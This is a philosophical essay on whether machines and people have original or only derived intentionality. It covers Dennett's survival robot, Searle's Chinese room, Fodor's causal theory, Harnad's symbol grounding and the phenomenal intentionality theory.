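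If no artefact can have original intentionality, the robot doesn't really plan or wonder, and any content its states have comes from its role as the sleeper's protector. Dennett then observes that the biologist Richard Dawkins had described human beings in very similar terms, as "survival machines" that carry genes into the future. The inference seems to be this:

1. The robot has only derived intentionality, because engineers designed it to serve the sleeper.
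2. Natural selection designed human beings to serve their genes.
3. So human beings have only derived intentionality too.

Dennett admits that it is embarrassing to derive human thought from genes, which cannot think, so he puts natural selection in their place. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but it can favour a design for one reason rather than another. For example, organisms have certain enzymes because they remove errors in the building of proteins, though the enzymes have no concept of an error. Dennett thinks this justifies speaking of what "Mother Nature" had in mind. He writes that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does, and that a shopping list in someone's head gets its meaning from a larger scheme of purposes, as a list on paper does.

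He concludes that people have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, since the meaning of a state could change without any change inside them. He also concludes that if the facts about selection support more than one interpretation of a state, there is no further fact about which is right.

The argument depends on its first premise. Someone who is sure that people have original intentionality, and who thinks the robot closely resembles them, could just as well conclude that the robot has it too. Dennett's argument is therefore a problem mainly for those who think that humans have original intentionality and that no artefact could have it.

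### What "derived" means

Even if the robot's intentionality is derived, it does not follow that ours is, unless engineers and natural selection both confer content in the relevant way. In *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, Horst (1996) distinguishes two things that people have meant by "derived intentionality". One concerns how a thing got its content. For example, the fact that a speaker's belief is about Lincoln helps cause the speaker's assertion to be about Lincoln. The other concerns what the word "meaning" means when people apply it to symbols.

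Horst explains the second sense with an example from Aristotle. A healthy person is in good health, while healthy food helps people to be in good health. The food is not in good health itself, so people do not get their health from health in the food. Perhaps "meaningful" works the same way. To call a symbol meaningful would then be to say that some thinker uses it to express a thought.

If so, Dennett seems to be looking for health in the broccoli when he talks of what Mother Nature had in mind. We understand the phrase by comparing selection with somebody who has a purpose, so we can't explain how people come to have purposes by saying that they inherited them from Mother Nature. Dennett could reply that we can't tell what explains what from how we use words. Food does make people healthy, through vitamins and other things that we can describe without the word "healthy". Likewise, selection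 might explain human thought through facts about which ancestors survived and why. This is a good reply, but it makes the explanation non-intentional.

The causal sense raises a different problem, because by Horst's definition, whatever passes on a content must already have it. Horst considers a strong reading of Dennett, on which genes are the ultimate source of content, and expects most readers to doubt that genes have meaning at all. On a weaker reading, Dennett is challenging Searle to say why derivation stops at beliefs. Cognitive scientists often explain beliefs by unconscious states that they also credit with content, so perhaps beliefs derive their content from something else. Horst thinks that meeting this challenge requires an account of what meaning is, and he is probably right. But even if beliefs do get their content from unconscious states, those states belong to the same person,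 so this doesn't help show that natural selection gives beliefs their content.

Haugeland's definition also requires derivative intentionality to have the same content as its source. A commenter on *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post about theories that extend the mind beyond the head, quotes the definition from a footnote: intentionality is derivative if it comes from "the intentionality of something else with the same content". When a woman thinks that there is a horse in the field, her thought doesn't copy an earlier thought of natural selection's, because natural selection never had that thought.

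The same condition is a problem for Dennett's first premise. Suppose that in 2290 the robot comes across a kind of machine that didn't exist when its makers were alive, and starts using a new internal symbol for it. Nobody gave the symbol its content, since none of the engineers had thought about such a machine. The robot may have many other symbols whose meanings the engineers chose, and the content of those would be derived. But it would be wrong to say that the content of all the robot's thoughts must be derived from its makers.

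If we dropped the requirement of the same content and called a state derived whenever its content depends on any other content, almost every thought would be derived, for reasons unrelated to evolution. The commenter points out that horses cause a person's "horse" symbol through perceptual states, which plausibly have contents of their own. Another comment gives examples from David Chalmers and Justin Fisher, such as imagination getting its content from perception and people learning some new concepts with the help of old ones. If all of these count as derived, the word no longer distinguishes a thinker from an encyclopedia.

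### Adams and Aizawa's reply

Fred Adams, who wrote a reply to Dennett with Ken Aizawa, gives a simpler diagnosis in the comments on the same post. He thinks that Dennett and many others blur the difference between causal and semantic derivation. Some causal process must have produced the first mind on Earth, so its contents were causally derived. Content is semantically derived only if one mind imposes a meaning on a symbol in another, so that the symbol means what the imposing mind intended and not what the other mind uses it to represent. Adams and Aizawa hold that the first mind on Earth had only non-derived content, because there was no other mind to impose meanings on it.

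*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) identifies four claims that Dennett appears to want to establish: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. The paper argues that he fails to establish any of them for the contents of thoughts.

The claims are also hard to reconcile. If there is no distinction, it makes little sense to say that humans have only one of the two kinds. And if humans have only derived intentionality, that intentionality must come from somewhere. Haugeland compared derived intentionality with a photocopied image, which "must derive eventually from something that is not similarly derivative". Dennett answers in the essay that the derivation ends with natural selection. But either natural selection has original intentionality, in which case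 there is such a thing, or it has none.

Dennett says that natural selection represents nothing, which suggests that it has no intentionality in any ordinary sense. If so, facts about selection might explain why human thoughts are about horses, but not because selection passes on intentionality of its own. Human aboutness would then be original but not fundamental. This is close to Millikan's own position, and it makes Dennett's conclusion less radical than it sounds, since Dennett has given reasons for thinking that our intentionality has an explanation, which Fodor also believed.

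Dennett could refuse the choice. The blog post suggests that he is something of a fictionalist, who doesn't believe in derived intentionality either. On this reading, describing something as having beliefs is a way of predicting it that tracks real patterns in its behaviour, and does not create any new property. This makes the four claims more consistent, but it means giving up the claim that human intentionality is literally derived. It also raises a problem that Adams and Aizawa call the "lone thinker". A creature with nobody around to interpret it could presumably still think, and if its thoughts don't get their content from an interpreter, we need to explain where that content comes from.

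Adams and Aizawa argue in a brief note that human development may produce some innate representations, but that these are not representations *for* the genes, because the genes do not use them. A gene does not learn anything from the brain it helped to build, whereas an encyclopedia article informs its readers and depends on their practices for its meaning.

In another note they allow that they may be wrong that thought came before language. Perhaps meaningful language somehow arose first, and people then internalized it. In that case language would have non-derived content and thought might not, but Dennett's claim that nothing has non-derived content would still be false.

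The distinction also matters outside the debate about machines. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto who relies on a notebook in place of his memory, and they count the notebook as part of his mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa disagree, partly because the writing in the notebook has only derived content. They hold that cognition consists of certain causal processes that involve non-derived content.

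Clark replies that the marks in the notebook might have both kinds of content. They look like English words, and their role in Otto's life might also give them the kind of content that ordinary memories have. The same might be true of the robot's states, whether or not Clark is right about notebooks. Its engineers might label one of its states "fuel", while the robot comes to use that state for any place where it can recharge, including a sunny hillside. The robot's use of the state might then give it a content that differs from the label's meaning. So showing that an artefact's states have derived content doesn't show that they have no other kind.

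### Does natural selection design minds?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues against comparing natural selection to an engineer. He first argues that a property is not derived just because something external partly explains it. His shirt is white partly because he did not spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. When people call a computer's intentionality derived, they mean that the programmer's work is enough to explain it.

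Philosophers disagree about whether natural selection even partly explains the traits of organisms. Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose that a mutation gives one of two siblings a useful trait, the other sibling dies, and the survivor has a daughter with the trait. The daughter has it because the mutation occurred and she inherited it. Her uncle's death made no difference to that. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain such traits when its effects accumulate over many generations. Nanay has argued against Sober elsewhere, but he notes that Dennett needs the disputed claim that selection helps to explain traits.

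This isn't a serious problem for Dennett. As Nanay says, even if selection can't explain why a particular person has a mind, it might explain why minds are common in the human population, and that is all Dennett needs.

Nanay's other objection is about functions. A designer's intention is enough to explain why a corkscrew has the function of opening wine bottles. Mass production doesn't change much, because a designer can give a function to everything of a certain type. But nobody designed the heart. Its function is to pump because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. This explanation works only if the present heart and the earlier ones belong to the same type, and Nanay asks what makes them the same type.

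We cannot group traits into types by their function, because their function is what we are trying to explain. We cannot group them by structure either, because fish hearts and crocodile hearts are built differently, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Grouping them by whether copies of the same genes produced them would wrongly put an eagle's wing in the same type as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. We could count only recent ancestors, but Nanay thinks there is no way to say how recent without asking when selection began to favour forelimbs for something new. He concludes that this brings function back in, which makes Dennett's explanation circular.

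A function theorist can escape the circle by tracing a wing back through its ancestors and asking which effect most recently caused selection to favour them. We can learn from this causal history that the answer is flight, without first deciding what the wing is for. If this works, selection can give a mind functions after all, but without any designer's intentions. That supports Millikan and Neander more than it supports the claim that our intentionality is derived.

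Nanay thinks that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours isn't, but he does not claim that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality must differ from ours. He says that anyone who wants to argue for a similarity will have to look at how actual computers work. That seems right, and an advantage of the survival robot is that Dennett describes at least some of what it can do.

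### What a machine could learn

Fred Dretske thought that computers lack access to what their symbols mean, which he considered essential to rational agents. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he denies that computers deal with numerical information in the true sense, because symbols must have some relevance for whatever manipulates them. A pocket calculator can add a customer's bill, for example, but it makes no difference to the calculator whether the numbers stand for dollars or degrees. Dretske argued that if a symbol's meaning comes entirely from the user, that meaning cannot help explain what the machine does.

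Dennett thinks this confuses two requirements. A state might mean something to an animal, in that its meaning matters to the animal's life, without the animal being able to tell what it means. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to push any other eggs out of the nest. This removes rivals for its foster parents' attention, but the chick surely has no idea of that. Dennett says its behaviour still has a point. Dretske would not count that point as the chick's own reason, because he denied that beliefs could be innate.

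When Dennett described the survival robot to him, Dretske replied that we could perhaps build an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. At first the robot's states would have only the functions its engineers had assigned. After the robot had learned from its surroundings for a while, its states might have natural functions, and so meanings of their own.

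This concession means that Dretske's objection to the computers he knew was about their history and how they used their symbols, not about their being artefacts. Adams similarly says that anyone who wants to build a mind out of a machine must give it symbols that are meaningful to the machine because of its own interactions with its environment. Although both believe in original intentionality, neither accepts Dennett's first premise as a claim about every possible robot.

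Dennett repeated Fodor's objection to Dretske that there is no clear point at which learning ends, and added that evolution resembles learning. If experience can give a creature's states natural functions over its lifetime, then trial and error over many generations could do the same for innate states. This is a good argument against Dretske's denial that anything innate has content, but it doesn't show that the content of learned states is derived. If anything, it suggests that original intentionality is more widespread than Dretske supposed.

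A critic might say that the robot's learning still depends on its makers, because they decided what would count as success. That is true of its overall goal of keeping the sleeper alive. But suppose the robot keeps using a particular inner state because that state has often led it to fuel. The engineers wanted it to find fuel, but they may have had no idea that this state would exist or what it should indicate. The state's content depends on what the robot found on those occasions. Parents also influence what their children care about, and nobody thinks this makes the children's beliefs derived.

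### Malfunctions and cryptograms

A learned state would still need content definite enough for the state to be wrong. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, where he imagines a sceptic who asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". Perhaps she means "quus", which gives the same answers as addition for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. If she has never added larger numbers, her past answers fit both.

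Any actual adding machine can break down, so appealing to one requires saying when it is malfunctioning. If it prints 5 in answer to 68 plus 57, it may be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine. Kripke writes that whether it is malfunctioning "is not a property of the machine itself as a physical object", and depends on what the designer intended. Dennett agrees about the machine but complains that Kripke won't say the same about people. In Kripke's text, someone answering the sceptic finds it bizarre to suggest he might not know directly that he means *plus*. As Dennett acknowledges, Kripke may not be speaking for himself here, though he is sympathetic to this response.

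The appeal to a designer cannot be a complete answer, even for machines. If the sceptic is right that nothing makes it true that a person means *plus*, then nothing makes it true that the designer intended the machine to add. Anyone who thinks designers have definite intentions already thinks something gives those intentions their content. If that something is a fact about how the designer's mind works or developed, it's an open question whether the same could be true of a machine.

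Dennett also doubts that a designer's intentions settle what an artefact is for. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. We learn more about what to expect from such an object by looking at what it does well than by asking its maker. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, groups the interpretation of texts, people, artefacts and evolved organisms together for a related reason. He thinks that in each case the interpreter looks for the reading that makes best sense of the thing, and that nothing beyond this settles what it means.

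The computer scientist John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, read Dennett's essay and sided with him against Searle. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) argued that philosophers' examples of artefacts with two equally good interpretations make content seem misleadingly arbitrary, because such artefacts are rare and occur only when a problem has some kind of symmetry or when the interpretations differ in a minor detail.

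McCarthy supported this with cryptograms. In a simple substitution cipher, every letter stands for another, and there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to pair them. Yet a message of a few dozen letters usually has only one sensible solution. The mathematician Claude Shannon had discussed the reason: if the key contains much less information than the message, a second key is extremely unlikely to turn the whole message into good sense too. McCarthy said that a chemistry book was as likely to be a novel in another language as a philosopher was to die because all the air molecules rushed away from his nose. He had two short cryptograms with two solutions each, but he thought a reasonably elaborate robot would admit only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals.

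This argument is persuasive about the robot as a whole. Every move the robot makes has to fit the beliefs and desires we attribute to it, so the constraints on interpretation accumulate as they do in a long cryptogram. Nobody could interpret four centuries of looking for fuel and avoiding danger as a game of chess. The argument also weakens the link between derived intentionality and indeterminacy, since a complex system's behaviour might fix most of its contents whatever its designers intended.

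It does not deal with Dennett's hardest cases, which involve small substitutions. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. All the gas they have met is methane, but they know no chemistry and would also call acetylene "glug". Nothing in their behaviour shows whether the word means *methane* or *gaseous hydrocarbon*. The two interpretations agree about nearly everything, so a longer record of the tribe's behaviour would not necessarily help. The same problem arises with quarters and quarter-balboas, and with horses and schmorses.

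McCarthy could call these minor details. Dennett would say there is no fact about them, while Fodor and Searle would say there is, at least for people. But the tribe's thoughts are clearly about an explosive gas, not the weather, and its members would be mistaken if they said "glug" when a marsh bird had made a noise. Their thoughts therefore have enough content to be wrong, and nobody outside the tribe had to supply it. If a robot's behaviour supported an interpretation equally well, the question would be whether its states need anything more to have content of their own.

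## The Chinese room: Searle and Fodor on what a program lacks

Searle would say that the survival robot needs something more, however well its behaviour fits an interpretation. In 1980 he argued that running a program can't give a computer's states content of their own, and that adding cameras and limbs doesn't help. In a reply published the same year, Fodor accepted the claim about programs but rejected the one about cameras and limbs.

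### A man with a book of rules

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

His main example was a program that the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers can infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could also answer the question of whether he ate it, because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants.

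Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He later receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with more rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. He can follow all these rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers, but Searle doesn't know this.

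Eventually his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, in the ordinary way. To somebody outside, the Chinese and English answers seem equally good, but Searle understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. The argument is roughly this:

1. Whatever program a computer runs, Searle could carry out the same steps by hand.
2. He could do this without understanding any Chinese.
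3. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle draws the same conclusion about intentionality in general. A program operates on symbols only by their shapes, so running it doesn't make the symbols about anything. He thinks any intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

In his reply to critics, Searle called the aboutness of real mental states intrinsic and said that other cases involve only "observer-relative" ascriptions. He applied that label both to the German sentence "Es regnet" ("it is raining"), whose intentionality is derived, and to the beliefs that some computer scientists had attributed to thermostats, which are a case of as-if intentionality. The symbols in Schank's program seem more like the sentence, since they meant something to Schank, but Searle's argument requires only that they have no content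 of their own.

Searle said that a man-made machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think, and that one made of other materials might too. He thought only experiments could settle whether other materials would work, just as only experiments could settle whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. In his view, any machine that thinks must have causal powers equal to those of a brain, and running a program doesn't guarantee that a machine has them.

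### Would a better program help?

Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer doesn't show that the memorised system fails to understand Chinese. The man's ignorance can't settle the matter, because Searle's critics never claimed that the man would understand. Searle later allowed that, for all he knew, another mind could be based on his mental processes without his knowing it. He insisted only that nothing can understand Chinese unless it attaches meanings to Chinese words, which is true but leaves open whether the memorised system does so. Settling that requires an account of what gives a symbol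 its meaning.

McClamrock (1984), in *Intentionality and Cognitivism*, a doctoral thesis that Fodor helped to supervise, distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "running the same program". In the weak sense, two things run the same program if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. McClamrock grants that this isn't enough for having a mind. In the strong sense, they must also process information in the same way. People who think that the mind is a kind of program mean the strong sense, and nobody has shown that Schank's rules describe what goes on in a Chinese speaker.

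But Searle meant his argument to cover the strong sense too, and he offered to follow whatever rules his critics proposed. He imagined a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man runs it by turning valves in a set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thinks it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.

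An example from the philosopher Georges Rey, which McClamrock discusses, supports Searle's claim about programs better because it doesn't depend on our reactions to strange systems. A computer runs through exactly the same states on a Wednesday and a Thursday. On Wednesday, President Carter takes the punched cards to be about Brezhnev, Vienna and 100-megaton bombs, and on Thursday, the chess champion Boris Spassky takes the same punches to be about chess pieces and moves. Nothing in the computation favours either reading. Such coincidences may be very rare in complicated systems, as McCarthy would say, but if even one is possible, a program doesn't determine by itself what its symbols are about.

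### A camera and a pair of arms

If the program doesn't determine this, perhaps the machine's connections with the world do. Searle had heard a reply of this kind at Yale, in which the computer is inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The robot could walk about, hammer nails and do something like eating, so it would deal with hamburgers as well as the word for them.

Searle first observes that anyone who gives this reply has already conceded that thinking isn't just symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot, in place of its computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out make the motors move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know either fact. He is still matching shapes according to rules. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and that its movements result only from its wiring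 and its program.

Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like a person, and we knew nothing else about it, we couldn't resist crediting it with thoughts. We credit dogs and monkeys with thoughts because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of much the same stuff as us. But Searle thinks that once we learned that a man in the robot was shuffling symbols he didn't understand, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

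Fodor's *Searle on what only brains can do* was one of many replies by philosophers and scientists published with Searle's article. Fodor agreed that running a program isn't sufficient for intentionality, but thought that the right causal links between symbols and things in the world would be. In his view, a link that runs through a little man in a robot's head is not of the right kind. He argued that Searle had shown at most that this link fails, and was wrong to infer that every other link would fail too.

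Fodor also saw no reason to stop explaining thought by symbol manipulation. He believed there was a good deal of evidence for such explanations, and Searle had offered nothing in their place. This is consistent with what Fodor conceded about programs, because computation is supposed to explain how one thought leads to another, while causal links are supposed to explain what the thoughts are about.

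Lycan gave a similar reply, and McClamrock quotes him as adding that a brain state described only by its formal properties has no content either. If the brain's symbols get their content from objects in the environment and from social circumstances, then the fact that a computer's symbols would also have to get theirs from outside is no objection to computers.

In 1980 Fodor couldn't say which links were the right ones. His later answer, the theory of asymmetric dependence, doesn't clearly exclude the man in the robot. Suppose the camera delivers a certain squiggle when a horse is in view, and the man's rules then lead the robot to fetch a saddle. A cow at dusk sometimes produces the same squiggle, but only because horses do. In his reply about protons and physicists, Fodor held that it doesn't matter what maintains the correlation between a symbol and the world. If so, it shouldn't matter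 that a man maintains part of this one, as long as he reliably follows the rules.

If the man sometimes passed on the squiggle because he was bored, his boredom would cause the symbol whether or not horses did, like the surgeon's electrode, and the symbol would fail Fodor's test. The theory therefore gives Fodor a reason to object only if the man is unreliable. If the man is reliable, Fodor could have said that the robot does have symbols about horses, and that it is no surprise if the man inside doesn't know what they mean.

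### Can Searle add any link he likes?

Searle replied that his thought experiment works against every causal link. In his example, egg foo yung can cause the Chinese symbol for it in any way we like, but the man in the room still has no way of knowing that it does, so the symbol remains a meaningless shape to him.

He presented this as a dilemma. If the causal link doesn't teach the man what the symbol means, it contributes nothing to the symbol's meaning. If it does teach him, it matters only because it has produced something else, his understanding of the symbol. So a symbol and its cause are never enough to give the symbol meaning.

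The first half of the dilemma relies on the idea that a symbol can't mean something to a thinker who doesn't know what it is linked to. This can't be true of the inner symbols people think with, if there are any. A woman who thinks about horses needn't know that she has an inner symbol for them, or how horses cause it. If she did have to know, she would need a thought about horses before her symbol could mean *horse*, and we would have to ask where that thought got its content. Searle shouldn't require this knowledge anyway. He thinks that brain processes produce intentionality, and nobody has to know about those processes to think.

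It also matters whose symbols the squiggles are, because Fodor's theory is about the symbols in which a creature thinks. The man thinks in whatever way English speakers do, and he only looks at the squiggles. Linking a piece of paper to egg foo yung wouldn't make him think about egg foo yung, just as sticking a foreign label on the right jar doesn't make a reader understand the label. If the squiggles belong to any thinker's inner language, that thinker is the robot. We can learn no more about what the robot understands from the man's ignorance than we can learn about what a person understands from the ignorance of a single nerve cell.

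The second half of the dilemma assumes that content must be something over and above the links, which Fodor denies. On his view, a symbol is about horses if it plays the right part in a creature's thinking and stands in the right relation to horses. Those conditions are enough, just as Picasso's having painted a canvas is enough to make it a Picasso. Fodor may be wrong about content, but Searle needs to argue that he is, and the dilemma only assumes it.

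Searle's reply exposes a weakness in Fodor's 1980 position. If Fodor can reject every proposed causal link as the wrong one, no example can count against his view. Searle pressed him to say what the right kind was, but his own answer, any form of causation sufficient to produce intentional content, was no more informative. Searle also admitted that he didn't know how the brain produces mental phenomena, so he left "the right causal powers" as unspecified as Fodor had left "the right causal links". Fodor at least later proposed an account definite enough for critics to attack.

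Fodor and Lepore later made the same complaint against Searle in *What Is The Connection Principle?*. By then Searle had said that a connection with consciousness distinguishes real aboutness from the ersatz kind. They reply that he has no account of why it should be consciousness rather than relative humidity or the time of day.

### Brains without surroundings

This exchange stems from a disagreement about where content comes from. Searle thinks that brain activity is enough to produce it. When he looks at a tree, light from it sets off a series of nerve firings that ends in a visual experience. If something else produced the same brain activity with no tree there, he would have exactly the same experience. It would be a hallucination, but it would still present a tree. So he holds that external causes determine only whether he really sees a tree. He adds that a brain in a vat could have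 all the mental states he has now, though most of its beliefs would be false.

McClamrock notes that Searle's example needs a brain that has always been in a vat if it is to show that internal processes are enough. If scientists removed a woman's brain last night, her thoughts could still be about trees because of her past dealings with trees. McClamrock suggests imagining that the brain, the vat and the computer that stimulates the brain all come together by chance from particles in space, so that no designer or ancestor could have supplied the content either.

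This is much like Swampman, except that Swampman can walk up to a tree. It is less obvious that the new brain could think about trees than that Searle's could. Its experience might be just like that of someone looking at a tree, but a sceptic will ask why this makes it about trees and not about, say, the states of the computer that regularly cause it. McClamrock thinks Searle confuses the qualities of an experience with its intentional properties. The Twin Earth case also counts against Searle, since in it the same things happen inside two people, but their thoughts are about different liquids.

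Searle claims only that internal processes settle content "in at least one important sense". Fodor defended a narrow kind of content that a person shares with their double on Twin Earth, so he and Searle don't disagree completely. But narrow content doesn't by itself make a thought be about water rather than XYZ. That also takes links with the world, which the robot reply was supposed to provide.

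### What counts as running the program

In 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Fodor distanced himself from his earlier version of the robot reply and proposed a stricter definition of what it is to run, or "instantiate", a program. This definition requires a symbol to be the immediate cause of what follows it. In an ordinary computer, one state leads directly to the next, but in the room a squiggle leads to another squiggle only because a man reads it, consults the rules and decides to obey them. If the definition is right, the man isn't running the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs, so his failure to understand Chinese is no evidence about that program.

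Searle thought this reply was desperate. He took Fodor to be claiming that the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to do so.

Searle seems to have the stronger argument here. A person can work through a chess program with pencil and paper, and it would be odd to deny that they are running it. Functionalists have usually held that it doesn't matter how a system gets from one state to the next as long as it does so in the right order. Fodor could answer that an account of mental processes should set a stricter condition. But that would only dismiss Searle's counterexample, without giving any reason to think that a machine whose symbols cause one another directly understands Chinese. Fodor's 1980 reply is stronger because in it he accepts that a program is insufficient and says what kind of thing is missing.

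### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls this gap the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* (2002), he argues that we can systematically interpret the symbols in a computer, but their meanings are in the heads of the people who interpret them and use the computer as a tool. Thinking can't consist only of such symbols, because then the interpreters' own symbols would need interpreters too, and so on without end. Someone who knows no Chinese has a similar problem using a Chinese dictionary, since each definition contains only more Chinese words.

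Harnad agrees with Searle that computation is not enough and with Fodor that the symbols need some connection to the world. But he complains that Fodor gives no clue how to make the connection. He offers the analogy of a robot that works perfectly in a simulated world but fails in the real one. Its designer might say it only needs connecting to the real world "in the right way", when the trouble is that it has the wrong internal states.

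Harnad's own proposal starts with a creature's ability to sort things. Mushrooms and toadstools affect its senses, and it learns by trial and error to eat the mushrooms and avoid the toadstools, which make it sick. He thinks neural networks are a natural candidate for the mechanism that learns to pick out the relevant features. Some sorting abilities may instead be inborn, like the frog's ability to detect bugs. The creature can then attach an arbitrary name to each category it can recognise, and these names are the grounded symbols.

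Once some symbols have this kind of grounding, others can get their meaning from descriptions. Someone who already knows "mushroom", "white", "red" and "spots" can learn what a toadstool is, without getting sick from one, by hearing that it is a white mushroom with red spots. Harnad calls this acquiring a category by theft instead of honest toil. He insists that not every category can be acquired this way, because at least some words must get their meaning through the senses.

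In the robot version of Searle's case, the man receives symbols that the camera's circuits have produced. He can do the robot's computing, but he can't replace its camera just by following rules. Harnad believes that a robot whose abilities depend on its sensors is therefore immune to Searle's argument. This seems right as a criticism of step 1, which is true of programs but not of whole robots. Searle would answer that the camera adds only more causes, but we have seen that his argument for this is weak.

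Grounding also allows for error, since a creature that eats a toadstool and falls ill has put it in the wrong category. But grounding doesn't determine content exactly. Harnad imagines a rare toadstool that looks identical to an edible mushroom and doesn't harm whoever eats it, but causes birth defects in their great-grandchildren. The eater could never learn to tell the two apart from the effects of eating them. Harnad accepts that categories learned this way are provisional and approximate, but says people can still describe the difference in words.

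Harnad connects symbols to the patterns that things produce on the senses, and says that the relation between those patterns and the things is external to the creature and inaccessible to it. This raises the problems of jade and the retinal image. Harnad says much more than Fodor about how an engineer could build a robot that sorts mushrooms, but much less about why the robot's symbol would be about mushrooms rather than mushroom-like patterns.

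### Is Fodor consistent about artefacts?

In 1980, Fodor held that a machine's symbols could have content if they had the right links with the world. But according to Dennett, Fodor said in 1985 that Searle was right about artefacts such as vending machines, and that they have only derived intentionality. Dennett has also described this remark as about robots, which makes it sound more sweeping.

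If Fodor meant that no artefact could have original intentionality, he contradicted himself. His reply to Searle requires only that a system's symbols have the right causal links to things in the world, and the rest of his theory makes no exception for artefacts.

But the remark is consistent with all this if Fodor meant that *existing* artefacts lack the right links. The vending machine lacks them. The robots of 1985 had few connections with the world, so even Dennett's other version of the remark could be true on this reading. The words "artifacts like that" also suggest that Fodor had a particular kind of artefact in mind.

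Another reason to read him this way is that Searle himself thought an artefact could have intrinsic intentionality if it had the causal powers of a brain. So in saying that Searle was right about artefacts, Fodor wouldn't have committed himself to the view that no artefact could think. This is still an interpretation of one remark in a conversation that we know about only from Dennett, who disagreed with the remark. Fodor's published arguments are better evidence of what he believed, and they don't rule out an artefact with thoughts of its own.

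*Artefacts*, a section of a textbook on AI, gives an independent reason for agreeing. In its thought experiment, scientists synthesise human beings from ordinary chemicals, with the same kinds of cells as ours. These people would presumably have beliefs and desires like everybody else, so being an artefact can't be what prevents a computer from having intrinsic intentionality. The textbook suggests that an ordinary computer is limited because it only receives, manipulates and sends symbols, and that its intentionality would deepen as engineers added sensors and ways of acting on its surroundings.

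Another question in the textbook is whether a machine with enough of these additions would still be an example of the computational theory of mind. This is a serious problem for strong AI, the view that the program is enough, but not for Fodor, who never thought that computation explains what symbols are about. A robot with enough ways of recognising horses might satisfy his theory while running an ordinary program. Whether a particular machine does so depends on how its symbols are related to the world.

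## A duplicate without experience: consciousness as the source of aboutness

None of the theories so far requires a thinker to experience anything. Imagine a duplicate of the woman who took a cow for a horse. Horses cause a symbol inside it, and cows at dusk cause that symbol only because horses do. Unlike Swampman, it has a history like hers: natural selection shaped its ancestors, and it spent its childhood learning about animals. It says "horse" when she does and walks over with a carrot. But it has no experiences, so the field doesn't look any way to it.

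On Fodor's theory and on Millikan's, the duplicate's states are about things in the world, because it meets the same conditions that she does. Fodor and Lepore use the name "intentional zombie" for a creature that has intentional states but could never have conscious ones, and they agree that it is plausible, at first sight, that there can't be any. They also note that all current attempts to naturalise aboutness assume that conditions can be sufficient for content without being sufficient for consciousness. Fodor's theory is one of those attempts, so he seems committed to the possibility of something he finds implausible, unless anything that meets his conditions must also be conscious.

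Some physicalists deny that anything could match a person in every physical respect and still lack experience. The example doesn't require an exact physical match, since the duplicate could be made of different materials, as long as its behaviour, causal links and history are the same as hers.

### The phenomenal intentionality theory

On a rival view, the phenomenal intentionality theory, the duplicate's states are about nothing, or only about what other minds make them about. "Phenomenal" refers to what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red or feeling pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), the theory holds that conscious experience constitutes some aboutness, and that all other aboutness depends at least partly on this kind. For example, anyone who has a visual experience as of a red cube thereby represents a red cube,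 even if nobody interprets the experience.

In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel compares two stories about how aboutness got into the world. In the causal story, it first appeared when brain states began to track things in the environment. In the second story, it first appeared with the right kind of experience. In both, it could then be "passed around" to sentences, paintings and traffic signs. Kriegel concludes that if the second story is true, there would be no aboutness without experience.

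In *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, Bourget (2010) makes the more exact claim that conscious states and underived intentional states are the same states. He counts a state as derived even if its content depends only partly on other intentional states. To show that conscious states are underived, he imagines a being that pops into existence, experiences the whiteness of a computer screen for a split second, and disappears. It never has another state with content, so its experience can't derive its content from one. Some patients with brain damage can see shapes but not colours, which is some evidence that one kind of experience can occur without others.

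Bourget argues for the converse on the grounds that every possible underived state is either an experience or an attitude, such as a belief or desire, and that all attitudes are derived. Millikan would presumably reject the first premise. On her theory, a frog's food signal has underived content, but it is hardly a belief and need not be an experience.

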